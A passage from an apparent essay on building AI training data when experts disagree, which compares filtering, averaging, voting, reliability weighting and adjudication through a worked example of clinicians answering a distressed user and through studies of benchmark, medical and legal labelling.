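Later training can change the balance again. The Beam team modelled how a behaviour spreads during reinforcement learning. If π is the share of answers that show the behaviour and L is its log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta \, g \, \pi(1-\pi)$$

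Here κη is a constant for the training method, and g measures how much better the behaviour scores than the alternatives. When g is zero, the behaviour stays at the level set by fine-tuning. The team estimated the constant from one run, and a related equation then predicted reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. If the model applies to clinical replies, selecting demonstrations matters most where the later graders have no preference. Graders who scored A, B and C equally would leave the split unchanged, but a slight preference for A would gradually increase its share.

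### Letting the most severe judgment stand

Developers also have to decide how to handle disagreement between reviewers. OpenAI adopted a strict rule for SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark from which METR took its tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks after passing a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and how unfairly its tests treated valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe rating and removed any task rated 2 or 3, so a single reviewer could rule a task out.

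The rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. If reviewers objected independently, each with probability p, the share removed would be

$$1 - (1-p)^3$$

and a p of only 32% would produce the observed figure. A majority rule would then have removed 24% of the tasks, and a rule requiring all three to object would have removed 3%. Real reviewers do not object independently, because an obvious flaw will strike all of them, so the individual rate was probably higher and the gap between the rules smaller. OpenAI itself thought the filter was probably overzealous, but accepted the loss in return for more confidence in the tasks that remained.

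The tasks that passed the filter were also easier. Reviewers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks, or roughly 377, would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, which was 45. On these figures, about 12% of the long tasks passed, compared with about 37% of the short ones. This may be because long tasks contain more flaws. Models scored better after the filtering even among tasks of similar length, which suggests that the filter removed many impossible tasks as well as difficult ones.

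The strict severity rule still let flawed tasks through. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 tasks that a strong model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI chose tasks that looked suspect, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but these flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of its 500 tasks. The severity rule only works if at least one reviewer notices the flaw. If three reviewers each independently have an even chance of noticing it, all three will miss it one time in eight. They could miss a flaw every time if only a specialist in that codebase would recognise it, and the original reviewers were not necessarily specialists.

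OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of another benchmark, in which five engineers reviewed each suspect task. When they disagreed, they passed the task on for further investigation instead of automatically removing it.

All of this evidence concerns labels on coding tasks. To see how the severity rule could affect demonstrations, suppose one clinician of each kind reviews the 100 replies to the distressed user, and a single objection removes a reply. Each clinician rejects 10% of replies for slips unrelated to the approach, but A rejects 60% of B's replies as unsafe. A reply by A or C then has a 73% chance of surviving (0.9³), while one by B has a 32% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4).

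| Rule | A: refer at once | B: keep talking | C: state that it is an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| A majority must object | 51% | 28% | 21% |
| One objection removes a reply, and A objects to B's approach | 60% | 16% | 24% |
| One objection removes a reply, and A and B object to each other's approach | 40% | 24% | 36% |

In the third row, one clinician's worry about safety nearly halves B's share and makes the dataset more cautious. This happens because the reviewers are looking for danger, and a reply so cold that it drives the user away does not count as dangerous. In the last row, B may also reject 60% of A's replies for being cold, and the dataset shifts towards C, whose approach neither A nor B objects to so strongly. The rule favours the replies that reviewers object to least, which are usually the cautious ones if reviewers are asked only about harm.

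### Keeping only what most experts endorse

Consensus filtering works from approval instead of objection. A developer shows an answer to n experts and keeps it if at least k of them endorse it. If each expert endorses it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it survives is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

Suppose a dataset has 70 routine prompts, whose answers each expert endorses 95% of the time, and 30 contested ones, on which the profession is evenly divided. If the developer keeps only answers that at least four of five experts approve, about 98% of the routine answers pass, but only 19% of the contested ones do. The filtered dataset has about 68 routine prompts and six contested ones, so the contested share falls from 30% to 8%.

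The contested answers that remain are also misleading. Each survived because the developer happened to draw a panel that mostly agreed, and a different panel might have endorsed the opposite answer. Measured agreement in the finished dataset would be reassuringly high because the filter had removed the evidence of disagreement.

Filtering by agreement suits questions with one right answer. The Beam team sometimes checked reference answers in mathematics and science by having several AI solvers work independently, and accepted a question only if the solvers agreed. It also dropped ambiguous questions. If competent solvers reach different numbers, someone has probably made a mistake or the question is unclear. Clinicians may disagree about a suicidal user even when the question is clear and none of them has made a mistake.

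The team also used a partial consensus filter on human ratings, where no single right answer exists. Five annotators rated each pair of conversational replies, and the team averaged the three closest scores. If the five scores were 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1, the recorded score would be 4.7 instead of 3.2, the mean of all five. The filter protects the data from two careless annotators, but it would also discard the scores of two who had noticed the same real problem.

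Filtering can also increase the share of hard cases in a dataset. ClinConsensus excluded cases on which AI models met more than half of the criteria, because a benchmark full of easy cases would not distinguish good models from better ones. The builder of a demonstration dataset could likewise reserve part of it for contested prompts, but would still have to decide how to answer them.

### Choosing only A, or leaving the message out

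If the developer keeps only A's replies, the model will immediately refer nearly every such user to crisis help. Its behaviour will be easy to predict and test, but it will also have A's weakness, since A accepts replies that avoid harm even if they do the user little good. Someone who has just asked not to hear about a hotline may close the chat, and the model will give the same reply to every user who would react that way.

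If developers drop the message because the clinicians disagree, the model will still answer the next user who writes something similar. Its answer will draw on pretraining, the tendencies of whichever model wrote the other demonstrations, and the most similar prompts in the dataset. If those prompts come from people who are sad after a bad week, the model might offer sympathy and advice about sleep, which none of the three clinicians would have written. They disagree about referral, but they all treat the message as a sign of possible danger, and dropping it leaves that agreement out of the dataset.

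Writers can also drop prompts themselves. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. This avoids wasted effort, but the model may most need guidance on prompts from users who cannot say clearly what they need.

### Coherence, accountability and cost

Despite these problems, selecting one expert can help more users than keeping all three approaches. Suppose A's approach helps 60% of the users who send this message, B's helps 55%, and C's helps 40%. A model that reproduces the original split helps 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 55 + 0.2 × 40, or 54.5%, while a model trained only on A helps 60%. A random mixture can never do better than its best component, so keeping all three approaches helps more users only if the model learns which users need which approach.

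But the developer has to know which approach is best. Choosing C would help only 40% of users, far fewer than the mixture, and nobody has measured the real figures. Selection is therefore risky without good evidence about outcomes, and screening by agreement with the researchers provides no such evidence.

Using a single expert doesn't guarantee consistent answers either. Pathologists often contradict their own earlier diagnoses of borderline biopsies, and A might answer the same message differently a month later. A dataset that covers several professions needs several experts anyway. If A writes the medical answers and someone who puts the client's wishes first writes the legal ones, the model learns to override users' wishes in medicine but defer to them in law.

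Selection can also make a developer accountable, provided the company publishes its choice. If a company states that it followed a safety-first clinician, critics can dispute that specific choice, whereas nobody is plainly responsible for a mixture. Ouyang and colleagues published their choice in detail. The Beam report sets out its ranking of principles and many of its filters, but describes the AI judges only as internally configured models and does not name the open-weights model that wrote some of the demonstrations. An outsider cannot trace those answers to any particular expert.

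The most practical defence of using one expert per item is cost. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons because more would have been expensive, and they kept the team small so that they could communicate closely with it. In GDPval, a professional took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task, worth about $361 at typical wages, while a grader took 109 minutes to assess a piece of work, worth $86. A second answer to every task would double the cost of writing, but a second expert could review an answer and mark it as contested for about a quarter of the cost of writing another.

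The developer also does not need a second answer to every prompt. Labellers marked 0.9% of the training prompts for the InstructGPT demonstrations as sensitive, or roughly 115 of nearly 13,000. Having two more people answer each of those would have added fewer than 250 answers. A dataset for medical or legal advice would contain a larger share of contested prompts, and someone would have to do some initial reviewing to find them. Even so, cost is a much better reason to use one writer for routine prompts than for the few where the answer depends on who writes it.

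## Averaging and voting

Clinicians' written replies cannot be averaged. Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that a mean requires numbers on a suitable scale, and a median requires at least an order from low to high. A vote requires only options, but two clinicians who write freely will almost never submit the same reply.

Developers therefore apply their formulas to experts' scores and votes rather than to the text. Experts can score several candidate replies, and the developer keeps the one with the highest average. They can also vote on the criteria in a rubric, which the developer then uses to choose among replies. A writer can also blend several replies into one, a kind of averaging without numbers. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from mathematics, simulations and labelling projects, and hardly any of it involves experts writing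 answers.

### Averaging scores

The mean of n experts' scores is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

*Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes a demonstration dataset built by averaging scores, with AI models in place of experts. Three models each wrote three answers to every instruction, and all three then scored the nine answers on a five-point scale. The answer with the highest mean score became the demonstration.

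Suppose clinicians A, B and C score four replies to the distressed user. The fourth reply has a little of each approach: some sympathy, a hotline number and a note that it comes from an AI.

| Reply | A's score | B's score | C's score | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers at once | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Keeps the user talking | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| States that it is an AI | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.3 | 3 |
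| A little of each | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.7 | 4 |

The mixed reply has the highest mean, though it is nobody's favourite. This might be sensible, since every other reply gets a 2 or lower from someone. But it depends on treating the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. If a 5 means the user will probably get help and a 4 only means the reply is decent, the developer might reasonably count each 5 as an 8. Each clinician's ranking stays the same, but the means become 4.0, 4.0, 4.3 and 3.7, and the mixed reply drops from first to last.

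Dietrich and List explain that an average is meaningful only if the scale is not arbitrary in this way. Temperature meets this condition because converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit before averaging gives the same result as converting afterwards. A five-point empathy score probably doesn't meet it. The median depends only on order, so the mixed reply has the highest median on either scale.

Averages also give experts a reason to exaggerate. C could make their own approach win by rating the mixed reply 1 instead of 4. Dietrich and List count this kind of strategic behaviour among the main problems with combining judgments.

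The effect of a strict rater depends on how the developer uses the mean. One psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues gave almost every reply a 2 for how clearly it stated the limits of an AI. Such a rater hardly affects which reply has the highest mean, because nearly every total includes the same 2. But if the developer keeps only replies with a mean of at least 3.5, that rater's 2 will exclude replies that two other raters scored 4.

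### Counting votes

The simplest way to combine answers to a yes-or-no question is a majority vote, which records only the winning side. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect judge whether each was sexist. Under majority voting, a comment that two of the three called sexist gets the same label as one that all three did, and a model that agrees with the third person is marked wrong. The AI models in the study made more errors on disputed comments, and because there were only two possible labels, each of those errors matched one speaker's judgment.

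A vote can also discard a problem that only one expert noticed. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), panels of AI judges looked for faulty steps in written reasoning. A majority vote found just 38% to 63% of the real faults, because the judges rarely marked exactly the same step. Counting every fault that any judge marked captured most of the benefit of having several judges. Similarly, if one clinician spotted a dangerous drug interaction that two colleagues missed, a majority vote would discard the warning.

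Nearly all the disagreements in HealthBench, a medical benchmark, are between two physicians, so there is no majority to follow. Using only criteria that experts agree on doesn't remove all disagreement, because physicians can agree that a good reply refers emergencies but disagree about whether a particular reply does so. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes training a health model on only HealthBench's consensus criteria, on which a panel of physicians had strongly agreed, and calls these criteria unambiguous. But Borgohain and Mariathas calculated a 22.5% disagreement rate among physicians applying consensus criteria.

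A developer could require unanimity instead. Wang, Ma and colleagues compared several rules for labelling sentences in privacy policies, each annotated by three people, in *Taking disagreements into consideration*. Classifiers generally scored best with labels on which all three agreed. However, the researchers tested each classifier on labels made by the same rule as its training labels, and unanimous labels may be easier to predict. Requiring unanimity also left very few examples of some topics. Only six of 13,209 sentences had a unanimous label for policies on "Do Not Track" requests.

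### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

Some raters are more careful than others, and a developer may want to give their votes more weight without knowing in advance who they are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patient records, where the true answer may be unavailable. The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each item i has one true label, z, which nobody observes. Rater j gives the label y with a probability that depends on z and on that rater's error rates, a. The method finds the error rates that make the observed labels most probable:

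$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \; \prod_{i} \left[ \, \sum_{z} \Pr(z) \, \prod_{j} \Pr(y_{ij} \mid z, a_j) \right]$$

The calculation usually alternates between estimating the labels and estimating each rater's accuracy. It can start with the majority vote on each item and estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they match it. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and re-estimates their accuracy from the new labels. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

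In the simplest version, which *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls the one-coin model, each rater has a single accuracy. In the full model, each rater has separate error rates for each true label, but this model often overfits small datasets, which could be a problem for a panel of a few busy specialists.

Suppose three raters with estimated accuracies of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 judge whether a reply is acceptable, and answer yes, yes and no. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that "yes" is correct is

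$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.256}{0.280} \approx 0.91$$

If the dissenter's accuracy were 0.95 instead, the probability of "yes" would fall to 0.46. One excellent rater would narrowly outweigh two good ones.

The Dawid–Skene model can work well when a true label exists. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with 12 raters, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With three raters per item, the model recovered 88.2% of the true labels, compared with 81.2% for majority voting. Without the two bad raters, the model's advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points.

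Assuming one true label causes trouble when experts differ in framework. As *Beyond Consensus* points out, models of this kind attribute disagreement to unreliable raters rather than to ambiguity in the item. Suppose clinicians A and B judge 100 replies, along with C, who shares A's views. All three agree on 80, but B dissents on the other 20, which all depend on when to refer. The model will give A and C an accuracy of 1 and B 0.8. A careless clinician who shared A's views but ticked the wrong box on 20 random replies would also get 0.8. If the developer replaced C with someone who shares B's views, A's accuracy would drop to 0.8 even though A's judgments had not changed.

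These estimates can affect which annotators a developer keeps, as well as the labels. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes it as conventional to score annotators by how likely they are to agree with the true label that the model infers. Dropping the lowest scorers could exclude a careful clinician for holding a minority view.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters, about 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. The groups held opposite views on some of the 500 items. As the share of divisive items rose, majority voting and the Dawid–Skene model still recovered the majority's labels but got more of the minority's wrong. Ivey and colleagues warn that a developer might mistake good raters who disagree for poor ones.

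NUTMEG estimates a separate true label for each group of raters. Its estimates of the raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with their actual competence, compared with 0.58 for an extension of the Dawid–Skene model. But it requires each rater's group as an input, and it needs more labels per item when a group is small. For a group making up 30% of raters, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy, but a group of 10% would have needed more than 15. Few developers could afford to have 15 specialists judge every reply.

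### The Condorcet jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out its conditions. The question must have one right answer, which does not depend on the vote. Each voter must have the same probability p of being right, greater than one half, and whether one voter is right must be independent of whether the others are. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is then

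$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The probability that a majority vote is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. If each clinician is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three clinicians and 92% of the time with 11.

Experts with similar training are rarely independent, even if they vote in secret. They learn the same concepts and methods, so they tend to make the same mistakes. They also see the same evidence, and Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is enough to violate independence in many expert panels.

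Suppose one message in five is misleading because the user sounds calmer than they are. Each clinician judges 85% of ordinary messages correctly but only 30% of misleading ones, or 74% overall. As the panel grows, its majority's accuracy approaches 80% rather than 100%, because a large panel misjudges almost every misleading message. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence condition "notoriously violated", but prove that large groups are still more reliable than small ones under more defensible conditions.

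Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgment predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance. If that meant each clinician was right 52% of the time when choosing between two equally likely answers, a majority vote of three would be right only 53% of the time.

When experts use different frameworks, there may not be one right answer. *Jury Theorems* suggests that in politics the real problem is often an ambiguous question, and the same may be true here. Asked which reply is best, A may consider which is least likely to end in a death tonight, while B may consider which is most likely to lead the user to treatment. Counting their votes together would then combine answers to two different questions. The developer could make the theorem more applicable by specifying one of these questions, but that choice would settle much of the dispute before anyone voted.

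Even if one framework is right, a larger panel may not choose it. Suppose B's approach is best but only 30% of clinicians share it. A majority of three randomly chosen clinicians would support it 22% of the time, and a majority of 11 only 8% of the time. Enlarging the panel would mainly make the vote a more reliable guide to which school has more members.

### The discursive dilemma

Voting can also produce a contradiction even when every voter is consistent. Suppose the clinicians vote on two premises and the conclusion that follows if both are true.

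| Clinician | Is the risk acute? | Does acute risk call for immediate referral? | Should the reply refer the user immediately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

B agrees the risk is acute but thinks an immediate referral would end the conversation. C would refer anyone at acute risk but does not think one message establishes it. The majority's position is inconsistent even though each expert's position is consistent.

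A rubric based on the winning answers would reward a reply that treats the risk as acute, explains that acute risk calls for immediate referral, and then makes no referral. None of the clinicians would write this reply, and it might well frighten the user without helping.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this problem the discursive dilemma. It generalises a puzzle from courts with several judges, where one majority may find that a valid contract existed, another that the defendant breached it, and a third that the defendant is not liable.

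If the developer counts votes only on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, the reply refers the user. Counting votes only on the conclusion gives the opposite result. The premise-driven approach can even override a unanimous conclusion. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but every condition passes by two votes to one.

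More sophisticated formulas do not generally solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent opinions, treat all members equally, apply the same rule to every proposition and always produce a complete and consistent set of judgments. Averages can be inconsistent too. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the first two. Their average estimates of productivity and employment imply a GDP of 3,090 billion euros, but their average estimate of GDP is about 3,016 billion.

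List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that majorities are consistent, and the dilemma does not arise, if the voters can be ordered so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of voters, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. The order B, A, C meets this condition for the clinicians' answers on the two premises, but not on immediate referral, which only A, in the middle, favours.

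*Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) gives another condition that a developer could check. Majorities remain consistent if every minimal set of contradictory propositions includes two that no voter accepts together. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so those two propositions cannot both win a majority. The clinicians' answers fail this condition too, since for every pair of the majority's three answers, one clinician accepts both.

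A developer can also have experts vote on whole replies instead of criteria. The winner will then at least be a reply that someone wrote, but the vote will not show why the experts preferred it.

### Blended answers

A writer who reads several replies and combines them can avoid obvious contradictions. In *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large models, an AI model combines several sampled answers into one. Its instructions are to answer the user directly without mentioning the sampled answers. Otherwise, phrases such as "combining the best of both responses" tend to appear in the result.

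Blending works well when the answers complement each other. If one clinician names a dangerous drug interaction and another explains when to seek emergency care, a reply with both is better than either original. But A's and B's replies to the distressed user conflict. A writer who combined them might give the hotline number and then ask what happened the last time the user called, and the user, whom B hoped to keep talking, may close the chat before reaching the question.

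A blended reply also doesn't show that the original writers disagreed. A model trained on all the clinicians' separate replies would usually follow one approach at a time, but one trained on blends would learn to give the compromise by default.

### When averaging helps, and its effect on values

Averaging works best when experts share a standard and make independent errors. Dietrich and List describe Francis Galton's 1907 report that about 800 people at an agricultural fair guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Some people guessed badly, but they were all trying to estimate the same quantity.

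Expert scores can be different. Suppose expert j gives reply i the score

$$s_{ij} = q_i + f_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

where q is the reply's quality by a standard that all the experts share, f is the effect of the expert's framework, and e is random error. If the errors are independent and equally variable, averaging n scores divides the error variance by n. The average of the framework effects remains, however many scores the developer collects, and its value depends on whom the developer recruited. Averaging several clinicians' judgments of whether a dose is correct is therefore much safer than averaging their views on when to refer.

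Results from ordinary raters also suggest that the benefit of combining labels depends on the task. Ivey and colleagues trained models to predict how different groups of people would judge the politeness or offensiveness of a text. Combining labels generally helped with politeness, and even a simple majority vote often reduced noise. For offensiveness, no method of combining labels was significantly better than training on all the individual labels.

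When experts disagree on an item, averaging or blending their answers tends to give the model a compromise. Jafari and colleagues describe averages of their psychiatrists' opposed ratings as "arithmetic midpoints" that match no individual expert's clinical judgment. They argue that such averages may be a new set of values with no basis in any clinical framework. A developer could still defend a compromise as fair to all sides, but might not find any clinician who would recommend the reply.

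A majority vote preserves a view that someone holds but hides the opposition to it. If five of nine clinicians prefer A's reply to every message, the dataset will contain only A's replies, as if the developer had hired A alone. The developer could still present the dataset as the judgment of nine clinicians, and users would have no reason to suspect that four of them disagreed.

Testing the model against majority labels may not reveal its values either. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and several smaller models trained on the labels scored fairly similarly overall, but GPT-5.6 Terra too often classified religious advice about modesty as sexist, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism. A developer who compared only the overall scores would not have known which of these tendencies they were choosing.

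## Adjudication by discussion, by a senior expert and by written policy

In adjudication, the experts discuss each disputed case until they agree, a senior colleague decides it, or the developer applies a written policy. Unlike a vote, discussion lets experts hear one another's reasons, which may change their minds. Adjudicators can also write a new reply, which a formula cannot do, so a developer could use adjudication on the demonstrations themselves. But nearly all the evidence concerns labels, mostly on medical images, sleep recordings and legal texts.

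### Three eye specialists who talked until they agreed

Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors grade the damage from photographs on a five-point scale. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists separately grade 1,958 photographs. The specialists then reviewed every photograph they had disagreed on, partly in their own time and partly in live sessions, until all three accepted the same grade.

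Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 of the 1,813 usable images, raising 97 and lowering 16. After discussion, the panel graded 210 images as moderate or worse, the level at which screening programmes refer a patient. The majority vote had missed 25 of these (11.9%), and each specialist had missed between 18% and 26%.

In these figures, the panel's final grade counts as the truth, so they measure how often discussion overruled the vote, which is not quite how often the vote was wrong. But many of the corrections were easy to check. Dust on a camera lens can look like a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and a specialist who recognises the speck can point it out to the others. Real microaneurysms are also easy to miss. When three general ophthalmologists voted on the same photographs, their majority differed from the panel on 193, and a retina specialist attributed 69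 of these differences to microaneurysms the ophthalmologists overlooked.

Other disagreements were about definitions. The official scale was unclear, for instance, about whether an image with numerous haemorrhages was moderate or severe. Many disagreements disappeared once the specialists agreed on more precise boundaries. They also found that they had been using different rules for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Some had counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye), and others only those within one. The panel settled on one disc diameter for these images, but the standard for another set of images in the same project was two. Agreeing on a convention makes labels consistent, but it doesn't show that the convention is right.

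Krause and colleagues trained their AI model on about 1.67 million images with ordinary rather than adjudicated grades. They used 3,737 adjudicated images to choose settings such as image resolution, and the 1,958 photographs to test the result. They conclude that adjudicating this small share of the data significantly improved the model. However, they also changed its architecture and enlarged its training data, so it is hard to tell how much adjudication contributed. They leave the effect of training on adjudicated grades to future research.

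A developer could copy this with little work by having clinicians agree on replies to a few hundred messages, then checking which version of a model comes closest to those replies. But the rest of the demonstrations would still conflict, and the model would learn from them all the same.

### Which disputes discussion resolves

Discussion often fails to produce agreement. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) studied 36 sleep technologists, who label each 30-second window of a night's recording with a stage of sleep. Working in panels of three, the technologists disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows. The members of each panel then took turns reviewing the disputed windows online. They saw their colleagues' labels and earlier arguments, and had to cite a guideline rule for each decision.

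After three rounds, 37% of the disputed windows were still unresolved. That probably overstates how many were impossible to resolve, because each technologist had only one turn, so the first to review never got to answer the others' arguments.

The best predictor of an unresolved dispute was disagreement about whether a particular feature, such as slow brain waves, was present in the recording. Part of this link is automatic, since technologists who choose different stages will tend to cite different features. But the link also makes sense because a rule like "if you see slow waves, choose this stage" cannot settle whether there are any slow waves. Similarly, clinicians A and B could agree to refer anyone at acute risk and still disagree about whether the distressed user's message shows acute risk.

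Some disputes have simpler causes. In this study's pilot sessions, experts sometimes disagreed because they were viewing the same signal at different scales, and they agreed as soon as someone adjusted the display. Clinicians may likewise disagree because they picture different users behind the same message, and a few more facts might settle their dispute faster than an argument.

#### Rank and confidence

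A panel that always agrees may only be deferring to one of its members. For *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three technologists discuss 30 disputed windows face to face. The technologists could declare a window irresolvable, but they reached a unanimous decision on all 30. These decisions matched one technologist's original labels with a kappa of 0.63, another's with 0.50, and the third's with 0.02, which is about the level expected by chance.

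The third technologist may have made more mistakes or may have given way more easily. It is impossible to tell which from the study, because nobody knows the true stage of sleep. In both the in-person and video pilot sessions for the 2019 study, group dynamics sometimes favoured the members who were most dominant or seemed most expert. Schaekermann and colleagues therefore hid the technologists' names and backgrounds in the main study and had them communicate in writing.

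The most talkative person can be right, however. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had non-expert online workers discuss whether product reviews were sarcastic and whether sentences stated that someone had lived or died in a particular place. Groups were more likely to agree if some members wrote much more than others. Where the researchers knew the right answer, these groups were also more likely to agree on it. Perhaps the person who had spotted the decisive detail had more to explain.

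Workers' answers became more accurate when they discussed their disagreements, but not when they only saw that others disagreed. Groups were less likely to reach agreement when members attributed their disagreement to a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. All three could apply to a dispute about how to answer a suicidal person. Such a dispute also has no answer key, so a developer could not check whether the clinician who talked most had more insight or only more confidence.

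#### If the three clinicians discuss the message

Suppose A, B and C meet to discuss the user who would rather not be here and does not want a hotline. They might agree to refer the user at once if the user mentions a plan, and otherwise to ask one question before offering help. If the clinicians rewrote all 100 demonstrations to follow this rule, the model could learn to treat users differently according to their risk. The original mixture could not teach this because the approach in each reply depended on which clinician wrote it.

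The model would then have priorities that none of the clinicians held before the meeting. Unlike with an average of their views, however, each clinician has considered the new rule and can explain why it is acceptable. This defence is weaker if B agreed only because A runs the department. The dataset would then contain A's values and a record that all three clinicians had approved them.

A developer can make this less likely by collecting each clinician's reply before the discussion, hiding their names, and letting them leave a case unresolved. It would also help to ask each clinician privately afterwards whether they would use the agreed reply with their own patients.

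### A senior expert as arbiter

Getting several specialists into the same room is expensive, so many projects have one more person settle disputes. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study of eye screening in Liberia, a senior retina specialist had the final say whenever two optometrists disagreed. In *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, a third person graded the disputed images, but the researchers used the median of the three grades.

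On a scale with several steps, giving the arbiter the final say can produce a different result from taking the median of all three grades. If two graders choose 1 and 3 and the arbiter chooses 4, the result is 4 if the arbiter has the final say, but the median is 3. Taking the median keeps the final grade within the range of the two original grades.

On a yes-or-no question, both methods give the same result as a majority vote among all three experts on every item, provided that the arbiter would have given the same answers without knowing that the items were disputed. The arbiter judges only the items on which the first two graders disagree, so the arbiter's answer always makes it two to one. That answer counts no more than either grader's, even if the arbiter is the most experienced of the three, and the arbiter never sees items on which both graders made the same mistake.

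In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2018) combined discussion with an arbiter. Two retina specialists took turns revising their grades, each seeing the other's grade and comments. If they still disagreed after each had graded an image three times, a separate senior specialist decided. Most of the cases in which the original graders and the AI had disagreed were ambiguous, and the adjudicators leaned towards finding disease because the images came from a screening programme. Their grades therefore reflected which mistake they judged worse as well as what was in the photograph.

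#### How one arbiter changed a legal dataset

The choice of arbiter can affect a large part of a dataset. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) studied French court decisions that apply an article of the Civil Code without citing it. Two of the researchers, both trained in French civil law, judged 1,015 passage-article pairs. They disagreed on 339, which a third legally trained researcher decided. The proportion of pairs labelled "yes" depends heavily on the rule for combining the researchers' judgments.

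| Rule | Pairs labelled "yes" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator decides | 508 | 50% |
| Second annotator decides | 681 | 67% |
| Either annotator says yes | 764 | 75% |
| Both annotators say yes | 425 | 42% |
| Arbiter decides disputed pairs | 450 | 44% |

The arbiter sided with the first annotator on 73.5% of the disputed pairs, which Floro and colleagues take as a sign that the first annotator read the law more restrictively than the second. But the arbiter was stricter than both. Of the 339 disputed pairs, the second annotator had said yes to 256 and the first to 83, while the arbiter said yes to only 25. The final number of yes labels was therefore close to the lowest possible, 425. An arbiter who said yes to every disputed pair would have raised it to 764.

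The pairs were unusually hard because the researchers kept only those that an AI model had labelled "yes". In a control sample of 100 pairs that the model had rejected, the annotators disagreed on two. An arbiter would have much less influence over a dataset of ordinary cases.

#### Where the AI models went wrong

Floro and colleagues trained several classifiers on these labels. Their best combination wrongly labelled 66 pairs "yes", and 45 of those were disputed. About 37 would be expected by chance, because disputed pairs that the arbiter rejected make up 56% of all the pairs labelled "no". The error rates were 14.3% on disputed pairs and 8.4% on the others. The higher rate may mean that disputed pairs are hard for people and models alike. All 45 errors on disputed pairs matched the judgment of one of the two annotators, so calling them errors depends on accepting the arbiter's view.

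The choice of labels changed which model looked best. The researchers also tested ten open-weights language models without training them on the task, and the table shows the accuracy of three.

| Labels used for scoring | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator's | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| Second annotator's | 47% | 67% | 69% |
| Final, after arbitration | 65% | 63% | 49% |

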